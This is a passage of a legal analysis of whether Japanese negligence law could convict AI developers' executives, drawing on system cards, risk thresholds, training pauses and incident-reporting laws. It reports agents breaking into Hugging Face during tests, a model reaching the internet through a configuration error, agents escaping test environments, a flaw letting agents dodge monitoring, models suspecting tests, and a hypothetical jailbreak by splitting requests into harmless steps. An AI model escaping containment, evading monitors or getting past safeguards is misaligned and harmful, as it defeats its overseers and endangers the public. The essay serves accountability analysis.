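One way to protect witnesses would be to punish the company and give individuals immunity in exchange for full accounts. The families' bill does the reverse, because it makes the company's punishment depend on an individual's offence. In February 2024 the lawyer Masato Takahashi told a Digital Agency group on new forms of transport, in *刑事免責制度の導入は国民（特に被害者）の理解が得られない*, that the public, and victims above all, would not accept immunity. He reminded the group that until the end of November 2008, victims had almost no rights in a criminal case beyond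 filing a complaint, and might not even learn the date of the trial. Victims who waited until then for a role in trials are unlikely to welcome a rule that prevents individuals from being tried.

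## Whether AI developers' risk assessments make a catastrophe foreseeable

Before 2005, nobody at JR West had written that a train could overturn at Amagasaki, so prosecutors had to argue that the executives should have worked it out. After a disaster involving artificial intelligence (AI), prosecutors would probably have more evidence. The leading developers publish a risk assessment with each major model, usually in a system card, which is a long report on the model's test results. In some of these reports, the developer describes how its model could help someone make a weapon capable of mass killing.

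Prosecutors could argue from such a document in four steps:

1. The developer wrote that its model could enable a certain kind of catastrophe.
2. Its executives approved the document.
3. That kind of catastrophe happened.
4. The catastrophe was therefore concretely foreseeable to those executives.

A developer's risk assessment that warned of the danger would defeat any claim that it had never occurred to anyone. Whether the assessment would prove foreseeability under Article 211 depends mostly on how definite the warning was and how closely the disaster matched it.

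### Findings from August to November 2026

OpenAI measures its models against the capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches Critical, the threshold above High, for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level of ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. It repeated the finding in its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, when it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

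Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use known types of these weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose skills are the main barrier to developing new types. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as "low", up from "very low" previously. Three weeks later it reached the same conclusions in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

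A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Anthropic again rated the risk from misalignment as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra | Critical hacking ability not ruled out |
| 1 September | Astra | Critical hacking ability reached |
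| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 treated as reached, CB-2 not reached, misalignment risk low |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 treated as reached, CB-2 not reached, misalignment risk low |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 not reached, misalignment risk low |

### A warning the company wrote itself

The TEPCO defendants could question the Long-Term Evaluation because a government body had written it and because it covered 800 kilometres of seabed. A developer has weaker grounds for questioning its own finding about its product. The finding also concerns a single model, so prosecutors would not face the difficulty they had in the Amagasaki case, where nothing distinguished the curve where the train derailed from thousands of others.

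Developers repeat their assessments at each release, which gives prosecutors a series of dates on which executives had the warning and decided to go ahead. But an executive who has read the same sentence in six system cards, with no disaster after any of them, may stop paying attention to it. A change in the wording, as when Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", is better evidence that he had a reason to reconsider.

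In the TEPCO case, the Tokyo High Court doubted the Evaluation partly because it seemed to cover places where an earthquake merely could not be ruled out. OpenAI's wording on 7 August is very close to that phrase. On the court's reasoning, OpenAI's first announcement would be weak support for a drastic precaution.

However, OpenAI could resolve its uncertainty by running more trials on Astra, and it did run more. Nobody could trigger an earthquake off Fukushima to find out whether the seabed there could produce one. An executive who leaves a question open when his own staff could answer it in a few weeks has a much weaker excuse than Muto, whose experts expected to need about three years.

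By 1 September OpenAI had reported a positive finding, on the grounds that Astra had discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during one test and had broken through the protections of a browser and an operating system in assessments led by specialists. The Japanese courts in effect asked four questions about the tsunami warning: what grounds its author had, how confident the author was, how widely other specialists agreed, and whether regulators had acted. OpenAI's finding and stated grounds answer only the first two questions.

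Anthropic's CB-1 finding is less definite. The company wrote that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having done so. A court should be slow to read this as an admission. In the TEPCO shareholders' suit, the Tokyo High Court did not accept that Japan Atomic Power had foreseen a disaster merely because it fitted waterproof doors. If courts inferred foresight from an AI developer's precautions, a developer that erred on the side of caution would be worse off than one that dismissed its doubts.

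### A capability is not a forecast

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described what the model could do "with the right tools and access", but did not estimate how likely anyone was to use it that way. It also wrote that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model. A prosecutor who relied on the finding about Astra's abilities would have to explain why the executives should not have believed the finding about its safeguards.

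Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between a model having a dangerous ability and a disaster happening. Suppose ten groups a year would try to use a model for mass killing. Each has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, and any group that does has a 5% chance of completing the rest of the attack. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 10 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If the true figures were all three times higher, the chance would be about 13%, and if they were all a third as large, it would be about 0.02%.

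System cards contain evidence about the second and third figures. In OpenAI's tests, for example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, so about one in 12 got past the first layer of protection. Estimating how many people would try is a job for the police and intelligence services, and the developer may know very little about it.

Anthropic wrote that its safeguards made the catastrophic risk from known weapons "low, but still not negligible". Concrete foreseeability has no minimum probability, so the word "low" would not end a prosecution. But it would not help a court much, because yearly chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 could both be called low even though they would justify very different precautions.

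Experts disagree about AI models, as they did about the seabed. Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts thought its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0. In another exercise, teams of biologists working with AI specialists had 16 hours to devise defences against an engineered crop disease. The best team of generalists outscored a team that included plant-disease specialists, but Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce experts, partly because it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for this conclusion and noted how much it depended on labour-intensive tests.

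People similarly dispute whether AI is greatly speeding up Anthropic's own research, which the company treats as a danger in itself. One of its tests is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi cites an estimate that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and objects that Anthropic could not confidently say the figure was below 2. Both sides can cite this estimate, much as both sides at the TEPCO trial could cite surveys of seismologists.

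Outside evaluators may not settle such disputes. Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, assessed the model's effect on AI research. But METR (2026) said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with its own thresholds, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

Tests can also become less reliable as models improve. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic said this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. An executive who knows this cannot rely completely on a good test result. Under Matsumiya's approach, though, he would be negligent only if a proper inquiry would have revealed the danger, and a sufficiently suspicious model may distort any inquiry.

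### What an executive's approval proves

A company's system card does not show who read it, and the one for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. The Japanese courts did not give much weight to a fact merely because it appeared in an executive's papers. A document at a meeting Yamazaki attended mentioned the Hokkaido derailment, but the judges did not think it had warned him about the danger at Amagasaki.

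An AI executive would find that defence harder to use. The four-page summary at the front of the Mythos 5.1 card includes the finding that the model could help someone make a known weapon and the change in the misalignment rating, so anyone who approved the release after reading only those pages knew of both.

Approving a model's release also matters because millions of people can then use the model without asking an executive. In this way, release is like discharging the waste at Minamata, which the Fukuoka High Court compared to pressing a button. However, a developer keeps more control than Chisso had over waste already in the sea, because it can monitor use and withdraw access.

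But the executive has also approved the parts of the card that say the risk is low. He is unlikely to be a biologist, and he can reasonably rely on his staff unless he has reason to doubt them. Prosecutors would therefore look for objections that don't appear in the published version. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November 2026 that some unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests. If an executive heard such a warning about a particular model and released it anyway, the minutes of the meeting where he heard it would help a prosecutor more than the system card. Prosecutors would need separate evidence against each defendant, as Katsumata's case showed.

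### Whether the disaster matches the warning

The third step of the argument depends on what counts as the same kind of catastrophe. Suppose a person with a science degree uses a model to make a known poison and kills a hundred people. Anthropic's description of CB-1 covers this case well, and it would hardly matter which poison he chose or how he got past the safeguards. Similarly, the executives in the Minamata case did not need to know which compound was in the waste.

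If a well-funded team developed a new weapon instead, the same card would help the defence, because Anthropic had considered that danger and concluded that the model was not capable enough to pose it. Prosecutors could try to describe both events as "a weapon made with the model's help". The Supreme Court accepted a fairly broad description in the Ikoma tunnel case, where foreseeing a fire from stray current was enough. But the missing earthing plate was meant to control every kind of stray current, whereas Anthropic distinguishes the two dangers because they require different abilities and possibly different safeguards.

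OpenAI named two ways hacking could lead to severe harm. A malicious person could misuse Astra, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Neither is in itself a death or an injury, which Article 211 requires. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so harm could meet the definition without anyone dying. A court could link the hacking to a death or injury by asking whether an intermediate event was foreseeable, as the courts did with derailment. For example, someone who can foresee an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers can foresee that a patient may die.

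Misalignment is the hardest case. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic described the danger as actions that could "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". This description is much closer to a general fear, since it identifies no victims or particular event. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes further, with a section on specific pathways. Its conclusion rests partly on the claim that its threat modelling, or account of how harm might occur, is sufficient. Executives could not easily call a disaster unimaginable if it followed one of the listed pathways. If it followed an unlisted one, a court would have to decide whether a careful developer would have thought of it.

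Japanese scholars developed the main positions on this problem for older technologies. Fujiki's apprehension theory would not require any pathway, and his argument that those who knowingly create unknown risks should answer for them applies to AI at least as well as to the new medicines he had in mind. Funayama would ask whether one could rationally predict that the danger might occur, and a developer's own risk assessment would be good evidence that one could. Under Maeda's approach, the seriousness of the harm could lower the degree of foreseeability required, and the model's value to its other users could raise it. Maeda's approach is the closest of the three to what the courts do, so the prosecution would have its strongest case if the developer had described the disaster in some detail.

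### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. The agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents ran on at least two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened.

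Whether such an incident makes a larger one foreseeable depends on how similar the two are. The earlier crush at Yahiko shrine counted as a warning of the fatal one. The freight derailment in Hokkaido did not count as a warning of the Amagasaki crash, because it happened in very different conditions.

If agents in a later test broke out in the same way and disabled a hospital's systems, the case would resemble Yahiko, because the agents and the test would be of the same kind as before and only the victim would differ. The Supreme Court's Akashi beach decision also suggests that prosecutors would not have to show that anyone could have predicted which outside system the agents would attack.

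The break-in would be much weaker evidence if a criminal used the released version of a model to attack the hospital, because the criminal would have chosen the target and got past safeguards designed for customers. OpenAI wrote that, judging by later tests, the safeguards it then used for released models would have prevented the July incident. That statement helps the company's defence over accidents outside its laboratories, but could badly damage its defence over another accident inside one. The TEPCO prosecution failed to prove that the protective works would have kept the reactors safe, whereas OpenAI has already written that an available precaution would have worked.

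The Kobe judges also relied on the fact that no railway had fitted speed checks to curves because of the Hokkaido derailment. AI developers, however, have reacted to incidents in their industry. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the break-in as one of two developments that had underscored the growing risks, and Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. After August 2026, a court could not say that no AI developer had reacted, and even a third company's executives would struggle to explain why the news had not alerted them to the risk.

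OpenAI's executives could cite its later tests in reply. The company built a simulation with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but how much a result of zero shows depends on the number of tests. Zero attempts in 300 tests, for example, would still be consistent with a true rate of almost 1%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, a company whose agents encountered such targets thousands of times could expect some of them to try to reach them.

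### Where the prosecution must prove awareness

Article 211 can apply to someone who never thought of the danger. Other legal systems often require recklessness for serious crimes of this kind, so a risk assessment could matter more there. Under the American Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. English criminal law generally requires that the defendant was aware of a risk that was unreasonable to take. A defendant's awareness is usually difficult to prove, but a risk assessment he approved would be strong evidence of it.

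A developer's risk assessment would not be enough to convict an executive who believed its rating of "low", because it would show only that he was aware of a small risk that his company had tried to control. The prosecution would also have to prove that the risk was substantial or unreasonable to take. Its case would be stronger with evidence that he did not believe the rating, or that he knew the safeguards were not working.

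Japanese law has no general category of recklessness between negligence and intent. A person who foresees that his act may cause a death and accepts that possibility can be guilty of an intentional crime, but a system card that describes many safeguards is evidence that the executives did not accept it. In 2011 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of the developer of Winny, a file-sharing program, on a charge of helping users infringe copyright. The court agreed that more than an exceptional few users were highly likely to misuse the program, but was not satisfied that he had recognised and accepted this. AI developers usually warn of disastrous misuse by very few people, so their warnings would not easily meet that test.

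A recklessness test also gives executives a stronger reason not to commission risk assessments, because the prosecution must prove that they knew of the risk. An executive who never commissioned an assessment is safer than one who commissioned and read it. Under a negligence standard, a court can at least consider what the executive should have found out.

### Whether prosecutions would make developers less candid

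Developers have so far published some information that hurts them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the August risk report's disclosure that Anthropic had not run the filters meant to block help with biological weapons on these chats for about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A prosecutor would probably find this more useful than any statement about the model's abilities, because the company had itself thought the precaution necessary. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after forming them and said it wanted to be transparent.

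These examples offer only limited reassurance, because the people who approved the disclosures probably had little reason to expect a criminal trial. They might have been more guarded after seeing a colleague prosecuted over a similar document. Reporting laws can require a developer to publish an assessment, but requiring a frank one is much harder. A company could keep the word "low" and drop "but still not negligible". It could report the median expert score without mentioning the chemist who gave a 0, and its staff could raise objections by telephone instead of in writing.

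Companies that sell shares to the public also face the opposite pressure, because they have to warn investors about their risks and may be sued for warning them too little. Anthropic did not find in the Mythos 5.2 card that the model had crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research. A day after releasing the model, as thezvi recounts, it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. The two statements can be reconciled, since the company's policy covers progress it either observes or expects. But a prosecutor would compare them and ask which one the executives had in mind when they approved the release. If companies respond by warning everyone about every risk, their warnings will become weaker evidence of what anyone foresaw.

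Courts could reduce the damage by using a candid assessment to prove what the executives knew, without treating it as an admission that the release was wrong. They could also refuse to accept ignorance as an excuse. Maeda's suggestion that failing to study a danger may itself be negligent applies more strongly to AI developers than it did to railways. No Japanese railway calculated which curves could overturn a train, but the leading AI developers do test their models for weapons and hacking ability, so a company that stopped testing would fall below its own industry's practice. Refusing to excuse ignorance would discourage companies from avoiding such tests, but would do little to stop them from writing deliberately vague assessments.

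Vague risk assessments do harm even before any trial. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up. Executives can make that kind of decision in time only if their staff are willing to tell them plainly, and preferably with numbers, how dangerous a model might be.

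## Which precautions the law could demand of an AI developer, and from whom

If an executive learns that an AI model may be dangerous, a prosecutor would have to say which of several possible responses the law required. Japanese courts judge whether the danger was foreseeable enough to require that particular response, so a warning too weak to oblige him to halt work might still oblige him to report it.

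### Five precautions and their costs

The table lists five precautions, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The last column is an inference from the Japanese rulings, not a rule that any court has stated.

| Precaution | Main cost | Warning that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Report a finding | Staff time and some embarrassment | A credible finding about this model, even a disputed one |
| Restrict access | Sales to some customers | Evidence that a particular ability is dangerous in the wrong hands |
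| Add safeguards | Computing power and wrongly refused requests | Evidence of a particular weakness |
| Delay release | Weeks or months of sales | A serious weakness that engineers could fix in that time |
| Halt training | Idle staff and equipment, and later models delayed | Evidence that the training itself, or the model it will produce, is dangerous |

Whether monitoring or delay costs more can vary from one model to another. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing power those models use, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. If a model used $1 billion of computing a year and earned $2.6 billion, monitoring it would cost about $200 million a year, while a two-week delay would cost $100 million in lost sales.

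A two-week delay does little to make a model safer unless the developer uses the time to work on it, whereas a stopped reactor becomes safer every day as its fuel cools. Prosecutors would therefore have to say what the engineers should have done during the delay. A $100 million delay that let them fix a weakness would be worth its cost on average if the weakness had more than a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster.

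### Whether halting training resembles closing a reactor

The Tokyo High Court required strong grounds for a shutdown largely because TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity and people's lives could depend on that supply. AI developers have no comparable duty, and halting training takes nothing away from existing customers. Withdrawing a released model is more like shutting down a power station, since hospitals and businesses may rely on the model.

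Developers stopped work several times in 2026. In August OpenAI said it had paused training of powerful models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It continued smaller training runs to test the models' behaviour and its new safeguards, but kept its largest planned run on hold.

OpenAI paused again after finding on 20 September that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and its internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI also shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1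 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its training during the year, and on 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed before restarting. On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. Neither organisation had verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

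A prosecutor could cite these pauses to show that a short halt is practical and useful. They are weaker evidence that the law requires one, because companies would hesitate to pause if a court treated every voluntary pause as a new legal minimum. The two OpenAI pauses were short, whereas a halt until researchers can prove a model safe might last for years and would need much stronger grounds.

OpenAI has since adopted a less drastic precaution than halting training. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and lets them practise on stored copies of web pages. It called this "the responsible approach" given the current state of monitoring and internet security. If OpenAI reconnected a model during training and its agents then attacked a hospital, prosecutors could argue that it should have kept to the approach it had called responsible, without having to argue that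 it should have stopped training.

### The benefits of a model and the behaviour of rivals

A developer would answer that delaying a model's release can also lead to deaths. In its law on advanced AI, California's legislature expected benefits in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. If a new model would save 1,000 lives a year, about 38 more people would die if it were delayed by two weeks. But it would be difficult to prove that the model would save that many. The judges in the TEPCO criminal case accepted that a shutdown could endanger people, but did not estimate how many. If a court accepted developers' claims on the same basis, almost any hoped-for cure would justify a hurried release.

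Competition is a weaker excuse if a developer would only lose sales by taking a precaution. Green Cross wanted to sell its unheated stock, and that did not excuse its executives. A developer has a better argument if a less careful rival would take its customers and expose the public to more danger, but it would need evidence about that rival.

The defence might also dispute avoidability by arguing that another company's model would have caused the same harm. If records show that a criminal had already obtained the same help from a rival's model, a judge could reasonably doubt that refusing him would have prevented the harm. The argument is much weaker if he would have needed months to find a substitute. It fails when a developer's own agents do the damage during a test, because no rival's model was involved.

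Courts would probably resist the argument in most other cases too, because two companies selling equally dangerous products could each use the other as an excuse. Green Cross would hardly have escaped liability by showing that the hospital could have bought another maker's unheated product.

### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require developers to report certain incidents. The Californian provisions below come from the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York provisions come from an amending bill published by the New York State Senate. That bill became law on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

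Both states regulate models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

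| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Without undue delay |
| Urgent deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, under a voluntary code |
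| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are civil and apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, sets the European duty to report for general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 101 sets the fines.

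The two states list the same four types of reportable incident. Three require harm that has already happened:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour
- death or injury after the developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about

The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The EU's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, also requires harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

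Incident rules like these are a poor match for the duty to report that Justice Kusano described. Under them, TEPCO would have had nothing to report in 2008, because it had only a calculation and no accident had happened yet. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California does not require a company to tell the Office of Emergency Services even about a specific and substantial danger to the public.

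Developers must disclose some findings before anyone is hurt. In both states, a large developer has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state office, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the dangers of using its models internally. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, comes closest to Kusano's idea. Signatories promise to send the AI Office a detailed risk report before release and to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

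### Whether failing to report could be negligence

Breaking a reporting law would not be enough to convict a developer's executive of professional negligence in Japan. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the executive could foresee the harm and that a report would have prevented it, which depends largely on what the recipient could have done.

California's Office of Emergency Services can review a report and pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law gives it no power to order a company to stop. New York's office can also review reports and send them to other authorities. The European Commission has more power, because Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets it ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, which could take longer than the danger lasts.

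The American federal government has acted quickly at least once. On 12 June 2026 it directed Anthropic to cut off access to two models for users abroad on national security grounds (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). A report that California passed to Washington might therefore produce an order, but that possibility would not be enough for a criminal court. The prosecution would need evidence of how officials treated similar warnings.

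A breach of the developer's own safety framework could be more useful to prosecutors. Both state laws require large developers to publish a framework that describes their capability thresholds and safeguards, and to comply with it. If the framework requires a filter once a model reaches a certain threshold, an executive who releases the model without one has ignored a precaution his own company chose. Katsurada was in a similar position when the *Kazu I* sailed in weather beyond the limits in its operating standards.

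Developers may also worry that reporting a serious incident will count as an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission says it does not, but that this has yet to be tested in practice. The Commission's assurance does not bind a Japanese prosecutor, who could still use the report to prove what the company knew and when.

### Chief executive, safety lead or engineer

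Japanese prosecutors cannot charge a company with this offence, so they would have to choose individuals. The chief executive usually has the power to stop a release, but Katsumata's acquittal shows that rank proves little when nobody explained the danger to the executive. A chief executive who had read a specific warning and overruled the people who gave it would be at much greater risk of conviction.

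The safety lead probably knows more than the chief executive but may have less power. If he recommended a delay and the chief executive refused, he has done roughly what TEPCO's engineers did when they took the tsunami figure to Muto. He would be a more plausible defendant if he could block the release himself, or if he kept the warning from those who could.

An engineer who finds and reports a weakness should be the last person charged, for the same reason that applies to TEPCO's tsunami engineers. But engineers can also create the danger. In September, a configuration error gave OpenAI's model access to the internet. If such an error led to deaths, the person who made it would resemble the worker in the Ikoma tunnel case, whom the Supreme Court held responsible for leaving out an earthing plate.

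The new laws will make it easier to trace who knew what. California requires large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously, and to share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, though an officer accused of wrongdoing in a report need not receive it. The EU's code calls for clear responsibilities, with oversight by senior management where appropriate, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. An AI executive who received staff warnings every quarter would find it harder to claim ignorance than JR West's presidents, who could say that information about individual curves never reached them.

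### The Florida investigation and the reach of Japanese law

Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI appears to be the closest thing so far to a prosecution of an AI developer over deaths, though it is not about negligence. Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT advised the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 on weapons, timing and location. The state is considering whether OpenAI aided the crime, which raises the question of what the company intended or knew, according to Mondaq's *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability For Developers*. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot gave general information that was already widely available, Dagens' *ChatGPT probed in first 'AI-assisted' mass shooting case* reports. Separately, Florida has sued the company, and several states have subpoenaed it over user safety.

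Uthmeier said his prosecutors would have brought a murder charge against a person who gave the same answers. The main difficulty, which his comparison leaves out, is that a chatbot can answer without any employee reading the conversation. Investigators have asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats. These documents may show whether staff had reason to expect such conversations.

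Japanese prosecutors would not need to prove intent under Article 211. Japan's Penal Code covers crimes committed in Japan whatever the offender's nationality, and Japanese lawyers generally treat a crime as committed in Japan if either the act or the harm took place there. The Code would therefore cover deaths in Osaka even if an executive approved the model in San Francisco. It would not normally cover the deaths of Japanese citizens abroad caused by a decision made abroad, because professional negligence is not among the offences to which it applies outside Japan. Prosecutors would also have to get the executive to Japan. The forced indictment of the Chinese fishing captain came to nothing because he had gone home.

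### One disaster in three versions

The following case is invented. No court has decided anything like it, so the likely results are analysis, not settled law. A Californian company releases an AI model that people in Japan can use. Two months later, a man in Osaka uses it to break into software that several hospitals rely on, and 60 patients die because staff cannot see their treatment records.

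The courts would probably acquit everyone if the company's system card had warned only in general terms that the model might help people carry out damaging cyberattacks and had rated the risk as low, and if nobody had found a way past the model's safeguards before the attack. The chief executive could foresee that someone might misuse the model, much as JR West's presidents could foresee that a train might overturn on some curve, but this would not oblige him to keep the model from the public. Prosecutors might instead accuse him of not having it tested properly, but they would then have to prove that a proper test would have revealed the method the attacker used.

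**A specific internal warning.** Three weeks before release, an engineer shows that anyone can get past the safeguards by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps. In her test, the model then breaks into a copy of the hospital software. She can fix the weakness in two weeks, and the safety lead recommends waiting. The chief executive reads the memo but releases the model on schedule. The attacker uses the same method.

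The chief executive would be in serious danger of conviction. The warning came from his own staff, rested on a test of this model and described almost exactly what happened, and the delay would have been short. The courts would have little reason to convict the safety lead or the engineer. The chief executive's best defence would be that the fix might have failed. Suppose the fix would have cut the attacker's chance of success from 80% to 2% per attempt. If the attacker could try 100 times, he would still have a chance of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, of succeeding at least once, and the court should acquit. If the company also closed accounts after five blocked attempts, and the attacker could not open another, his chance would fall to about 10%, though some judges might still see that as reasonable doubt.

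**A specific warning that nobody reports.** A month after release, the engineer discovers both the weakness and the flaw in the hospital software. Her colleagues disagree about whether an ordinary criminal could repeat the attack. The chief executive orders a three-month study, and nobody warns anyone outside the company. The attack comes a month later.

The dispute among the staff would help him against a charge of failing to withdraw the model. It would help him much less against a charge of failing to report, because reporting takes little effort and an executive can do it before the experts agree. The result would then depend on whom he should have told. If he were charged with failing to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, he would probably be acquitted, because the Office could not have ordered him to do anything. A charge of failing to tell the maker of the hospital software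 would be much stronger. The maintainers of Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, released corrected versions after OpenAI told them about a flaw its agents had found. Prosecutors would still have to show that the maker of the hospital software could have produced a correction within the month, and that the hospitals would have installed it.
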